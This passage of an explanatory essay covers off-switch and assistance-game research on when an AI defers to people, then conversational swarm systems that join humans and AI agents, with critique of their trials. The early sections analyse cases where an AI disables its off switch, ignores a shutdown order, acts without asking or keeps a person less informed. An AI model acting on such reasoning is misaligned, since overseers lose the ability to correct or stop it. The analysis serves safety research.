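When the possible gain and loss are equal, an AI that leans towards acting should defer to a person only if the person is less likely than the AI to be wrong. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the AI becomes more confident or the person becomes less reliable. Greater intelligence could cause both, since a more capable AI will be confident more often and will propose actions that are harder for people to judge.

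A robot can have reason to defer even as it grows more confident, if a bad action would do much more harm than a good one would do good. If a bad action did 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, a robot that was 99.9 per cent sure would still defer to someone who erred up to about 9 per cent of the time. But deferring to an official who approves everything is worth exactly as much as acting alone, so even a slight burden in asking her would give the robot a reason not to. Tired reviewers come close to approving everything.

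Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed the case in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option is then

Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

where r measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes certain, σ² falls to zero and takes the whole first term with it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

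Making the robot as unsure as possible would be the wrong way to fix this, because the robot would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more value is lost when the robot has more actions to choose from.

They also don't think an AI should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. That seems obviously correct. But a superintelligence might reasonably conclude that a health official understands its plans about as well as a toddler understands traffic, and nothing in the game would then make it defer to her.

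### A wrong model of what people want

The argument for deference assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the AI considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which it may not be. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. With 10 per cent probability, a programmer has made a sign error and the AI values the gamble at 2 or 54 instead. Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty AI always gambles.

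Talking to the person doesn't help, because the AI could learn her preferences perfectly and still work out the wrong value from them. It also ignores her if she tells it to shut down. The gamble loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average, while the most she can gain from any round is 2.

Carey's partial remedy is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. The person can then order the safe action and shut the AI down if it gambles, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This relies on one small piece of code being right, whereas Russell's approach relies on the AI's whole picture of human preferences. However, a faulty AI would still avoid situations in which the command works if it could.

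Less dramatic mistakes also affect how much an AI obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys too little if its model omits something people care about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. Suppose the ministry's AI can't represent fairness between language groups. When the official keeps moving patients whose notes are in a second language up the list, the AI may mistake this for carelessness and trust her less. Designers should therefore include too many possible human concerns rather than too few, but they can't include one that nobody has thought of.

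The AI can also misread people's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a woman build one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, her only sensible next move is to put a block at the side. For shape B, she could equally well put it at the side or on top. The robot assumes she chooses her moves as if she were working alone.

Suppose she wants A but the robot starts 80 per cent sure that she wants B. She puts a block at the side, a move that is twice as likely if she wants A. The robot's belief in A rises from 20 to 33 per cent, so it still finishes B. It also finishes B if she puts a block on top. No move gets her the shape she wants, even though the robot is trying to help and is updating its beliefs correctly given its own assumptions.

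Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat her moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side means A. They prove that this approach resolves the ambiguity after one move in a limited class of games. They also argue that it makes the robot more responsive even to people who don't mean to signal anything. In the ministry, a single edit to a list would rarely be so clear, because it could have a dozen explanations.

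### An AI that has learned enough

Even with a perfect model, the AI may eventually have nothing left to ask. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can make mistakes it can't undo. If one untested action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, the agent can't safely find out which is which by trying them. Their agent therefore asks a human mentor in unfamiliar situations and relies on what it has learned in familiar ones.

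They prove that, under certain assumptions, both the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approach zero over time. For illustration, if the number of questions equalled the square root of the number of decisions, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million, so the rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

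Plaut and colleagues, who include Russell, present this growing self-sufficiency as a success, and for a surgical robot it would be. *Should Robots be Obedient?* likewise concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly. But an AI of this kind needs people only for information, and it can stop consulting them once it has enough. It may not need to get the information from them directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of evidence might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

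One reply is that people never finish forming their preferences. The standard game treats θ as fixed, but officials who have never rationed a drug may form their views only while doing it, and may change them after meeting the patients who missed out. An AI that allowed for this would have a lasting reason to ask for their judgement. If it instead assumed θ was fixed, it might treat a sincere change of mind as a mistake.

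*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead makes deference a goal in its own right. The AI it describes has five separate goals, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The first has so much weight that no gain on the others can make up for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that such an AI always waits in a one-round game, even if it knows more than the person, and that a weaker guarantee holds for longer interactions.

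This solves the problem of fading uncertainty but puts the burden back on the official. An AI that always waits will send her everything, and Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes that she switches it off whenever its action would make things worse. He points out that an AI can accept correction and still do harm. Developers would also have to instil the five goals accurately, and his guarantees weaken as the errors grow.

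### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

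| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

The person and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she agrees only if the version is 2.0. The four outcomes are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4. So even an AI that shares a perfectly rational person's goals can have a reason to bypass her.

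The AI could tell her which type of code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if it can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies. But sharing only some of it can make the AI defer less often. This happened in another example, where more detailed information let the two coordinate better, with fewer questions. They also found that extra information can lead to worse results if the person ignores what the AI's decision to ask reveals. An AI trying to help her might then have a reason to keep her less informed, which would undermine her independence.

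Full disclosure may be practical for one fact about a piece of code. But if a superintelligence's reasons for an action would take an official years to read, it can't realistically tell her everything it knows.

### When to ask and when to step in

More recent models account for the burden of asking. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can intervene only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the person is no worse off. The simplest way to meet those conditions is to give both the same reward. The result is then almost true by definition, and giving the AI that reward is still the hard part.

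One test of the idea used a simulated grid where an AI's usual route ran through lava. The AI learned to ask near the lava and the simulated overseer learned to intervene there, which eliminated violations. In a second test, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, language models played both the AI and the overseer. These tests show that two programs can learn to coordinate, but not whether the approach works with a human overseer, who gets tired.

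Asking works only if the person understands what the question means. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the operator can't see this and puts the risk of such a hazard at 30 per cent. The move is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot predicts that asking wouldn't change her decision, so it pulls the item without asking and brings down the stack.

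The robot and its operator want the same outcome, and the robot knows about the danger. If they had agreed that the robot asks only when it sees a hazard, the operator would have taken its question as a warning and stopped it. Tong shows that repeated experience can partly fix this problem, as the operator learns what the robot's questions mean. But an agent that asks about every harmless command teaches its user that its questions mean little.

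*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to existing language models without further training. The system lists several things the user might mean, predicts how the user would answer a question under each, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if this improvement outweighs the trouble of answering. For example, if its best guess is worth 6 and an answer would raise that to 9, it should ask when the trouble of answering is rated 1 but not when it is rated 4. When users can easily correct a result afterwards, the system often acts first.

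On a test of household planning with users simulated by language models, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of user preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions. It also asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Some of that decline may be reasonable, because thinking can resolve an ambiguity, but it suggests that better reasoning alone won't make an AI consult people when it should.

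### Are current models trained this way?

No published account shows that any of today's leading models learned mainly by playing assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues described training on human feedback as the dominant method in 2025 and listed assistance games for language models as future work. They also noted that rating single replies discourages clarifying questions, since a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) still found that existing training gave agents little guidance on when to ask. Researchers have begun to train models directly to make that decision. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), for example, taught models to weigh the drawbacks of asking a question.

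In the largest demonstration so far, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant wasn't told the design, and there were more than 10^400 possible designs. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed fewer actions to finish with its help than alone. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. But every block in a house can be scored against a definite blueprint, and the ministry has no comparable standard for rationing a drug fairly.

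The ministry must also satisfy more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that serves many people with different preferences. It notes that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and that people may act strategically to mislead the AI. A hospital director who knows that the AI infers her needs from her orders has a reason to order too much. An AI that defers faithfully to the official has no reason to ask the 40,000 patients what they consider fair, unless someone has made their preferences part of its goal.

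## How do systems that join people and AI into one group work?

A hybrid collective could bring some of the 40,000 patients into the decision instead of putting one official in charge of an AI. On a slide, the management scholar Thomas Malone contrasted the two approaches as "humans in the loop" and "computers in the group" (Malone, 2018).

### Groups as superintelligences

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's companies and governments don't qualify, because they are among the existing systems it must outperform. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that such a collective is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts, and that adding members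 or organising them better can improve it.

Others use a much lower standard. In *Superminds*, Malone argues that groups can be far smarter than individuals. He defines a supermind as any group whose members act together in ways that seem intelligent, such as the editors of Wikipedia (Asian Management Insights, 2023). The economist Glen Weyl goes further. He said in November 2025 that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligent, because they can do things that people can't do alone (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*).

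This disagreement is mostly about where to set the threshold. A carmaker builds cars that no employee could build alone, which meets Weyl's threshold but not Bostrom's. Louis Rosenberg's standard, that a group must outperform each of its members, is very hard to meet if one member is an AI smarter than any person.

None of these definitions requires a collective to include people permanently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a plausible route to superintelligence in which many AI agents specialise and coordinate, much as people do in organisations. It attributes the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation, and AI agents could have both. Whether people matter to a collective therefore depends on how it works.

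### Pulling a shared puck

Rosenberg (2016) described his puck software, UNU, more fully. He modelled it on how honeybees choose a nest site. Scout bees vibrate their bodies to back rival sites until one site has enough support. In UNU, the puck starts in the middle of everyone's screen. Each person pulls it with a graphical magnet and can change the pull at any moment, so people give input continuously instead of casting one vote. In one session, 90 people chose among six possible priorities for the US Congress.

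The puck has mass, damping and friction. Rosenberg gives no constants, but an equation of motion for such a puck might look like this:

m × a = F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ − c × v − f

Here m is the puck's mass, a its acceleration and v its velocity. Each F is one person's pull. The damping term, c × v, grows as the puck speeds up. Friction, f, opposes the motion and can hold a stationary puck in place.

Suppose 50 people pull towards one answer with a force of 1 each, and 40 pull just as hard towards the answer directly opposite. The net pull is 10. If friction can resist a pull of up to 12, the puck stays still until two people change sides. If friction is only 4, the puck speeds up until damping balances the remaining 6 units of force. A heavier puck would take longer to reach that speed, which would give people more time to respond.

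Pulling the puck towards one answer can also hold it back from others. If a person pulls with force F at an angle θ to the direction of another answer, her pull towards that answer is F × cos θ. For the answer directly opposite, this is −F, so she opposes it with her full strength.

How one person's pull affects the other answers depends on the layout. If six answers sit at the corners of a hexagon, someone pulling the puck towards one of them at first also pulls it towards the two beside it, with half her strength. She starts to oppose a neighbouring answer only when the puck is more than halfway to it. Supporters of two similar answers placed side by side could therefore help each other, so an organiser should shuffle the positions.

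The equation leaves out a layer of software. Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, explains that algorithms infer people's relative conviction from how they move their magnets. So even in this system, a program interprets what people do. But everyone can watch the puck, and no AI puts anyone's opinion into words. The drawback is that people have no way to explain why they are pulling.

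### Dividing 100 people into 14 conversations

Unanimous AI introduced conversational swarm intelligence in 2023 to let large groups exchange reasons. The method, also sold as Hyperchat AI, splits people into small discussion groups and links their conversations through AI agents.

A single large conversation doesn't work because people have to take turns. In five minutes, seven people can each speak for about 43 seconds, but 100 people would get only three seconds each. Rosenberg puts the ideal size at four to seven. At 10 to 12 people, a discussion becomes a series of monologues, and above 15 to 20 it is more like a presentation.

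Suppose the ministry first tries the method with 100 people. The software divides them into 14 subgroups of seven or eight, whose members talk by text, voice or video. Each subgroup also has a surrogate agent, an AI that relays points from other subgroups and adds none of its own.

In subgroup 3, a carer objects to treating the sickest first. Her father lived far from a hospital, so doctors tested him late, and his records made him look healthier than he was. The surrogate agent has to recognise this as an important point and condense it. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent passes on a favoured outcome, reasons for or against it, and an estimate of the speaker's conviction. The carer's point might become "against sickest first, because remote patients get tested late; strongly held", with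 no mention of her father.

A central program called the matching engine decides where the point goes. It records the points each subgroup has already encountered and, from the new ones, sends the point it estimates will most challenge the subgroup's prevailing opinion. If subgroup 9 favours treating the sickest first, it may well get the carer's objection. Subgroup 5, which favours a lottery, might hear that a lottery would let some patients die when the drug could have saved them.

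People who receive a challenge may change their minds or push back, and any good objection can spread to other subgroups. Their reactions also help the software estimate how firmly they hold their views. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who just accept the conventional wisdom reveal little about how strongly they believe it. However, under this rule a subgroup doesn't hear a representative sample of opinion. Even if 90 of the 100 people agree with subgroup 9, its agent will tend to bring it arguments from the other ten.

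Subgroup 9's surrogate agent waits for a suitable moment and then raises the point naturally in the conversation. It adjusts its wording and emphasis to convey how strongly people in other subgroups feel. *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) describes an early pilot that split 241 people into 47 subgroups. The pilot's agents spoke in the first person and passed points only to a neighbouring subgroup. In the later design, a point can go from any subgroup to any other.

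Splitting people into subgroups limits the influence of loud or senior participants. A hospital director may dominate her own subgroup, but in other subgroups an agent presents her argument, and it has to persuade people without her there. Each of the 14 conversations also starts with a different idea, so whoever speaks first has less influence over the whole group.

### How the software reads a decision

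The group doesn't have to vote at the end. When Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans to forecast games, a language model read each person's messages and estimated what she believed and how strongly. There were four options, since the group could back either team and stake 10 or 20 points on it. For each person, the software divided 100 per cent of support among these options. It then calculated the group's forecast as a weighted mean:

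W = −2 × w₁ − 1 × w₂ + 1 × w₃ + 2 × w₄

Here w₁ and w₂ are the group's average support for staking 20 and 10 points on team A, and w₃ and w₄ are its average support for staking 10 and 20 points on team B. If the four shares are 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent, W is −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.3. The group therefore picks team B, but without much confidence. The researchers treated any W between −0.08 and 0.08 as a toss-up.

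This method counts conviction as well as opinion, and the model has to estimate conviction from how people write and respond to challenges. Someone who sounds unsure and gives no compelling reasons gets less support for the larger stake than someone who argues confidently. In the ministry's discussion, a lawyer and a patient writing in her second language might feel equally strongly, but the model could easily rate the lawyer's conviction higher.

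A weighted mean also requires answers that lie along a scale. The ministry's three rules don't, because nothing lies halfway between treating the youngest first and drawing lots. The software could instead report the rule with the most support. Either method can produce a result when time runs out even if nobody has changed their mind, so a group can "converge" on an answer without agreeing.

Participants also see a chart of support while they talk. It first covers only their own subgroup, then one or two others as well, and finally everyone. The designers expand the chart in stages because people who see the majority's opinion too early may simply follow it.

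### Agents that add something of their own

A contributor agent adds facts or arguments that no participant has raised. One program could both do this and carry messages between subgroups, but Unanimous AI uses separate agents so that people can tell whether a point came from another person or from an AI.

Some contributor agents speak only when asked a question. Others decide for themselves when to speak. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested one of these in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*. A language model repeatedly checks the latest messages for uncertainty about a fact, a claim that conflicts with the evidence, or missing information. The system weighs the urgency against how recently the agent last spoke. If someone in the ministry's discussion wrongly said that the drug didn't work in patients over 80, the agent could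 search the web for a trial, then post a short message with its source.

In the study, each agent joined four or five baseball fans who were forecasting games. The agents sent 310 of the 1,766 messages, or 18 per cent. Schumann and colleagues intended the agents to supply evidence and reasoning and leave opinions to people. That distinction is hard to maintain because an agent chooses which facts to bring up, even if those facts are accurate and useful. One group doubted the San Francisco Giants because of their pitching. The agent reported that the Giants' pitcher had recently played well, and the group became slightly less confident in the opposing team.

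Unanimous AI has also tried agents that openly take sides. Before the 2026 football World Cup, it brought together 44 fans and 11 AI agents, all of whom could argue for their own positions (Unanimous AI, 2026). The company wrote in *We've Been Busy* (2026) that the agents took part "as peers", but its account does not make clear whether their support counted towards the final ranking. If it did, an organiser could shift the result by adding more agents, which is much easier than recruiting more people.

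In the ministry's trial, each subgroup would have its own contributor agent. Rosenberg expects the agents to raise different facts in different subgroups and the most useful facts to spread. But *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) warns that adding AI doesn't necessarily make a group more diverse. If all 14 agents use the same language model and search the same web, they may find mostly the same facts.

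Contributor agents could keep a discussion going without people, but surrogate agents would have nothing to pass on.

### What one participant hears

In the ministry's trial, a participant hears directly from about six other people. She hears from the other 93 only through an AI's paraphrase. The table lists the points at which AI shapes what she hears or how the system interprets her.

| Stage | What the AI does | What she doesn't see |
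|---|---|---|
| Condensing a discussion | Selects points and rewords them | The remarks it left out |
| Matching | Selects a point and routes it to her subgroup | The points it sent elsewhere |
| Delivering a point | Words it and chooses the moment | The speaker's own words |
| Measuring support | Estimates each person's view and conviction, which feed into the chart | How it reached each estimate |
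| Contributing | Selects a fact, words it and decides when to speak | The facts it found but didn't use |

A surrogate agent must be very selective because it has so little time. In Schumann and colleagues' study, the contributor agent sent 0.59 messages a minute, and people sent 0.66 each. At those rates, the other 93 people would write about 300 messages in five minutes, while a surrogate agent would deliver about three. Even if each of those three combined several remarks, most of what people said would never reach her.

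Any large group has to select what information its members receive. Weyl gives the example of Japanese factories that told workers about the parts of the production process most relevant to their jobs. He notes that nobody can explain everything about making a car to every worker, so someone has to bet on what matters. In a conversational swarm, software makes a different bet for each subgroup. The participant could check a contributor agent's fact by following its source, but to check a surrogate agent's paraphrase, she would need to read the original conversation.

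In larger groups, people rely on AI even more. Unanimous AI's platform could handle up to 400 people at once in 2025. For thousands of people, Rosenberg and colleagues propose grouping the subgroups into larger groups, with a matching engine at each level. With 10,000 people, each participant would still hear directly from about six others, but from the rest only through AI.

People don't all have to take part at the same time. If a second batch of 100 people meets a week later, each of its subgroups gets an extra surrogate agent that represents the first batch. The newcomers can argue with that agent, but the people it represents are no longer there to correct it. Rosenberg suggests that if the first batch is large enough, a later one could be a single person, who would talk to a "Pluribus Agent" representing everyone before her and hear from no other human.

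### Combining judgements without a conversation

A hybrid group can also work without any AI taking part in the discussion. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person chooses between the two answers. At least one person therefore always supports the final answer, and nobody sees the AI's advice before judging.

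This takes more human work than having one person review each case. Suppose a person and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32 per cent of cases, and a second person must judge those, so 100 cases will need 132 human judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets and found that the second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

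The ministry could use this method to decide whether two records belong to the same patient. The official's judgement would be independent of the AI's, unlike when she approves a finished list. But if she and the AI make the same mistake, no one else reviews the case. The method also suits questions with a few definite answers better than a debate about fairness, because the participants never hear one another's reasons.

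Other designs give some judgements more weight than others. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and language models. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) tested a method that gives more weight to accurate members, usually the language models, and to groups of people whose judgements complement theirs. A system can learn these weights only from past cases with known answers. The ministry could collect such cases for diagnoses, but it has no known answer to whether a lottery is fairer than treating the sickest first.

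### Why the shape of the network matters

Who communicates with whom also affects what a group decides. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on networks of people, AI agents, and both together. In human groups, dense connections help with easy problems because a good solution spreads quickly. Sparser networks often do better on hard problems with many tempting but inferior solutions, because people explore longer before settling on one.

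Rosenberg presents the ability to send a point from any subgroup to any other as an improvement on fish schools, where information passes only between neighbours. Spreading ideas this quickly could help the ministry choose among three familiar rules. But if nobody has thought of the best rule yet, it could make a decent early idea popular before anyone finds a better one.

Two features of the design may reduce this risk. The first is that the matching engine keeps sending each subgroup arguments against its current view, which should slow agreement. Hemmatian and colleagues cite evidence that groups do best when the network and its members' habits have opposing effects, such as when a fast network is combined with a way of learning that preserves disagreement. They also report that networks which become denser over time can outperform any fixed network. The second feature, a chart of support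 that gradually covers more subgroups, works on a similar principle, but no study has shown that it has the same benefit.

Surrogate agents resemble what Hemmatian and colleagues call an AI broker, which connects otherwise separate groups of people. They conjecture that a broker will spread information faster but also distort it and make the groups more alike. Much of the evidence on hybrid groups comes from small, short studies.

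The matching engine is closer to what they call an edge controller, an AI that decides who connects to whom or who sees what. They argue that such a controller can change how a group explores and agrees more than any single member could, and that a badly chosen objective can harm the whole network. In the ministry's trial, the objective is to challenge each subgroup. If an engineer changed the objective to reassuring each subgroup, the same 100 people could have a very different discussion and might never find out why.

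## Do such groups outperform their members and AI alone?

Before the ministry invites hundreds of people, it would want to know whether their decision is likely to be better than one it could get more easily. The answer depends on what the group is compared with. A group can beat its average member without beating its best one. It can also beat every member and still do no better than a quick vote among the same people, which needs no special software. An AI working alone might do better than the group, any of its members, or the vote.

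Unanimous AI ran or helped run every trial of its conversational swarms described below, usually with a co-author at Carnegie Mellon University, so the researchers' choice of comparisons is worth checking.

### A jar of gumballs and an IQ test

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues showed 241 people a photograph of a jar of gumballs and asked them to pick the best of ten estimates of how many it held. They each answered a survey alone and also discussed the question for four minutes in linked subgroups. The jar held about 660 gumballs. The average individual was off by 55 per cent, and the mean of all the survey answers was off by 25 per cent. The estimate from the discussion, a weighted average of the views people expressed, was off by 12 per cent.

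This was one question about one jar, so it can't show how often a swarm would win. The mean is also a fairly weak benchmark, because a few wild guesses can shift it a long way. Francis Galton's 1907 study of guesses at the weight of an ox inspired the trial. He used the median, which is less sensitive to wild guesses.

The researchers also asked GPT-4, then a leading model, and its estimate was off by 42 per cent. Its method was sensible, but it miscalculated the jar's volume. It guessed that the jar was 15 centimetres wide and 25 tall, which gives 4,418 cubic centimetres, but it wrote 1,767. With the volume calculated correctly and a typical allowance for the gaps between packed balls, it would have estimated about 675 gumballs, an error of 2 per cent. Some of that accuracy would have been luck, since GPT-4 had only guessed the jar's size. Because the result depended on an arithmetic mistake,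 the comparison is a poor guide to how a swarm would do against AI today.

The IQ test had more questions. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, gave groups of about 35 people a test in which they had to choose the image that completed a pattern. The groups discussed each question for up to four minutes and got 80.5 per cent right. A separate set of 35 people who took the test alone averaged 45.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. The researchers converted scores into IQ with the formula

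IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − 45.7) / 18.6

which gives the groups an IQ of 128. The average person who took the test alone gets exactly 100 by definition. The groups therefore scored 128 relative to paid online participants, who may differ from the general public.

None of the people who took the test alone scored as high as the average group. This is the best evidence that a swarm can outperform all of its members, although those members didn't also take the test alone.

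To compare the groups with a simple vote, the researchers repeatedly drew individual tests at random and sorted them into imaginary subgroups. They took the most popular answer in each subgroup, then the most popular across subgroups. This method scored 64.1 per cent, or an IQ of 115. The real groups scored 13 IQ points higher.

Rosenberg and colleagues used this comparison to assess what the AI agents added by linking the subgroups. But the people in the imaginary groups never talked to anyone. With a visual puzzle, one person who sees the pattern can explain it to four others, who can check it themselves. Most of the gain could have come from these conversations within subgroups, even if the agents added nothing. A fairer comparison would have included groups of five that talked without any agents.

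### Better than most members

The groups faced a harder task in fantasy sports, where players choose real athletes and score points according to how those athletes perform. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) had groups of 25 to 30 people choose American football players over 11 weeks. The groups outperformed 66 per cent of the people who chose alone in a survey. In ten fantasy baseball trials the same year, groups of 25 outperformed 72 per cent, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making*.

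In both sports, the groups also beat the most popular survey choices, so discussion seems to have added something a vote would have missed. But about three in ten individuals beat the groups, so the groups fell short of Rosenberg's standard for collective superintelligence.

### What a fact-finding agent adds

The fantasy baseball trials also tested a contributor agent called Infobot, which answered questions about players' statistics. Groups had Infobot in half of the trials and scored slightly higher with it, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Five trials on each side were too few to detect anything but a large effect, so Infobot may still have helped a little. It does seem to have made the discussions more balanced, with fewer people dominating.

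Participants' opinions of Infobot were much more positive than the scores. According to The Living Library, 85 per cent agreed that Infobot's information made their decisions stronger. Rosenberg's 2025 chapter puts the figure at 87 per cent and doesn't mention that the scores barely differed. In VentureBeat's *I asked an AI swarm to fill out a March Madness bracket*, he wrote that 87 per cent of participants felt the whole system of linked conversations "led to significantly better decisions", so an opinion about one agent became apparent support for the entire method. People's impressions are weak evidence here, as they were in Yan's study, where participants felt in control while approving actions they had never asked for.

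Schumann and colleagues ran a better test in 2026, using the agent that searches the web without being asked. For each baseball game, they gave the agent to a random half of the small groups, then switched it to the other half for the next question. Each group therefore made forecasts both with and without it.

| What the groups forecast | Correct with the agent | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
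| Which team would win | 42 of 55 (76.4%) | 33 of 55 (60.0%) |
| Whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure | 21 of 51 (41.2%) | 22 of 49 (44.9%) |
| Both together | 63 of 106 (59.4%) | 55 of 104 (52.9%) |

The agent appears to have helped people pick winners but not forecast runs. Over both tasks together, the difference is small and could easily be due to chance. Schumann and colleagues suggest that participants knew too little about forecasting runs to use the agent's facts. This explanation is plausible and resembles the earlier finding that AI advice helped people who could recognise birds more than people who couldn't recognise fake reviews. But they proposed it after seeing the results, and a direct test of whether the agent helped more on one task than the other fell just short of the usual standard of evidence.

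The groups with the agent also picked winners more often than the 56.2 per cent implied by the betting odds. This result is weaker than it looks because the 55 forecasts covered only about 17 games, so a single upset could make several groups wrong at once.

The trial also had no condition in which the agent made its own forecasts, although it had read the statistics and could easily have named a winner. If it would have been right 76 per cent of the time alone, the people added nothing to its accuracy, but the combination is impressive if the agent would have managed only 60 per cent.

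### Forecasts against the bookmakers

Betting odds are a demanding benchmark because they reflect the judgement of people with money at stake. *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on groups of 20 to 25 fans who predicted the winners of 59 baseball games. Surrogate agents linked the subgroups, but no agent supplied outside facts.

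The headline result was 78 per cent accuracy on 27 "high confidence" forecasts, compared with the 57 per cent implied by the odds. A forecast counted as high confidence if the group expected a team to win by at least 1.5 runs, a common betting line. On the other 32 games, the groups were right 41 per cent of the time, compared with an implied 53 per cent. Over all 59 games, they made 34 correct forecasts, and the odds implied about 32.

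Separating confident forecasts from doubtful ones can still be useful. A ministry could act on a group's confident judgements and investigate the rest, but only if the group's confidence also predicted its accuracy on new questions. The basketball study that followed could have tested this, because its groups again showed their confidence by choosing a small or large stake. Rosenberg and colleagues report accuracy separately for favourites and underdogs, and for lively and quiet discussions, but not for small and large stakes.

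The basketball fans forecast 56 games "against the spread". In such bets, bookmakers give the weaker team a head start in points, so that each side has a roughly even chance of winning the bet. Six forecasts were too close to call. The groups got 31 of the other 50 right, or 62 per cent.

Someone tossing a coin would get 25 right on average. The probability of getting at least 31 right by luck is

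P(X ≥ 31) = Σ C(50, k) / 2^50, summed from k = 31 to 50

or 0.059. Researchers often treat results below 0.05 as statistically significant, so this one narrowly misses. It is also a one-sided figure, which counts only luck in the groups' favour. A two-sided test, which also counts equally extreme bad luck, gives 0.12.

To make money, a gambler has to do better than a coin. On the usual terms, she stakes $110 to win $100. If she wins a share w of her bets, she breaks even when

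w × 100 = (1 − w) × 110

which gives w = 110/210, or 52.4 per cent. A forecaster who was only good enough to break even would get 31 or more right about 11 per cent of the time. The study reports that the groups would have made an 18.4 per cent return, but this is just the 31 correct forecasts expressed in money. With so few games, the groups' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 74 per cent. They might be excellent forecasters or might be guessing.

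### How 62 per cent became 68

The study also reports that, leaving out the 12 forecasts with the least conversation, the groups got 26 of the remaining 38 right, or 68 per cent. The probability of doing that well by guessing is 0.017. This would be stronger evidence if the researchers had committed to the cut-off before seeing the results, but they don't report having done so. In the baseball study, they had instead divided discussions at the average rate of conversation.

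| Forecasts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
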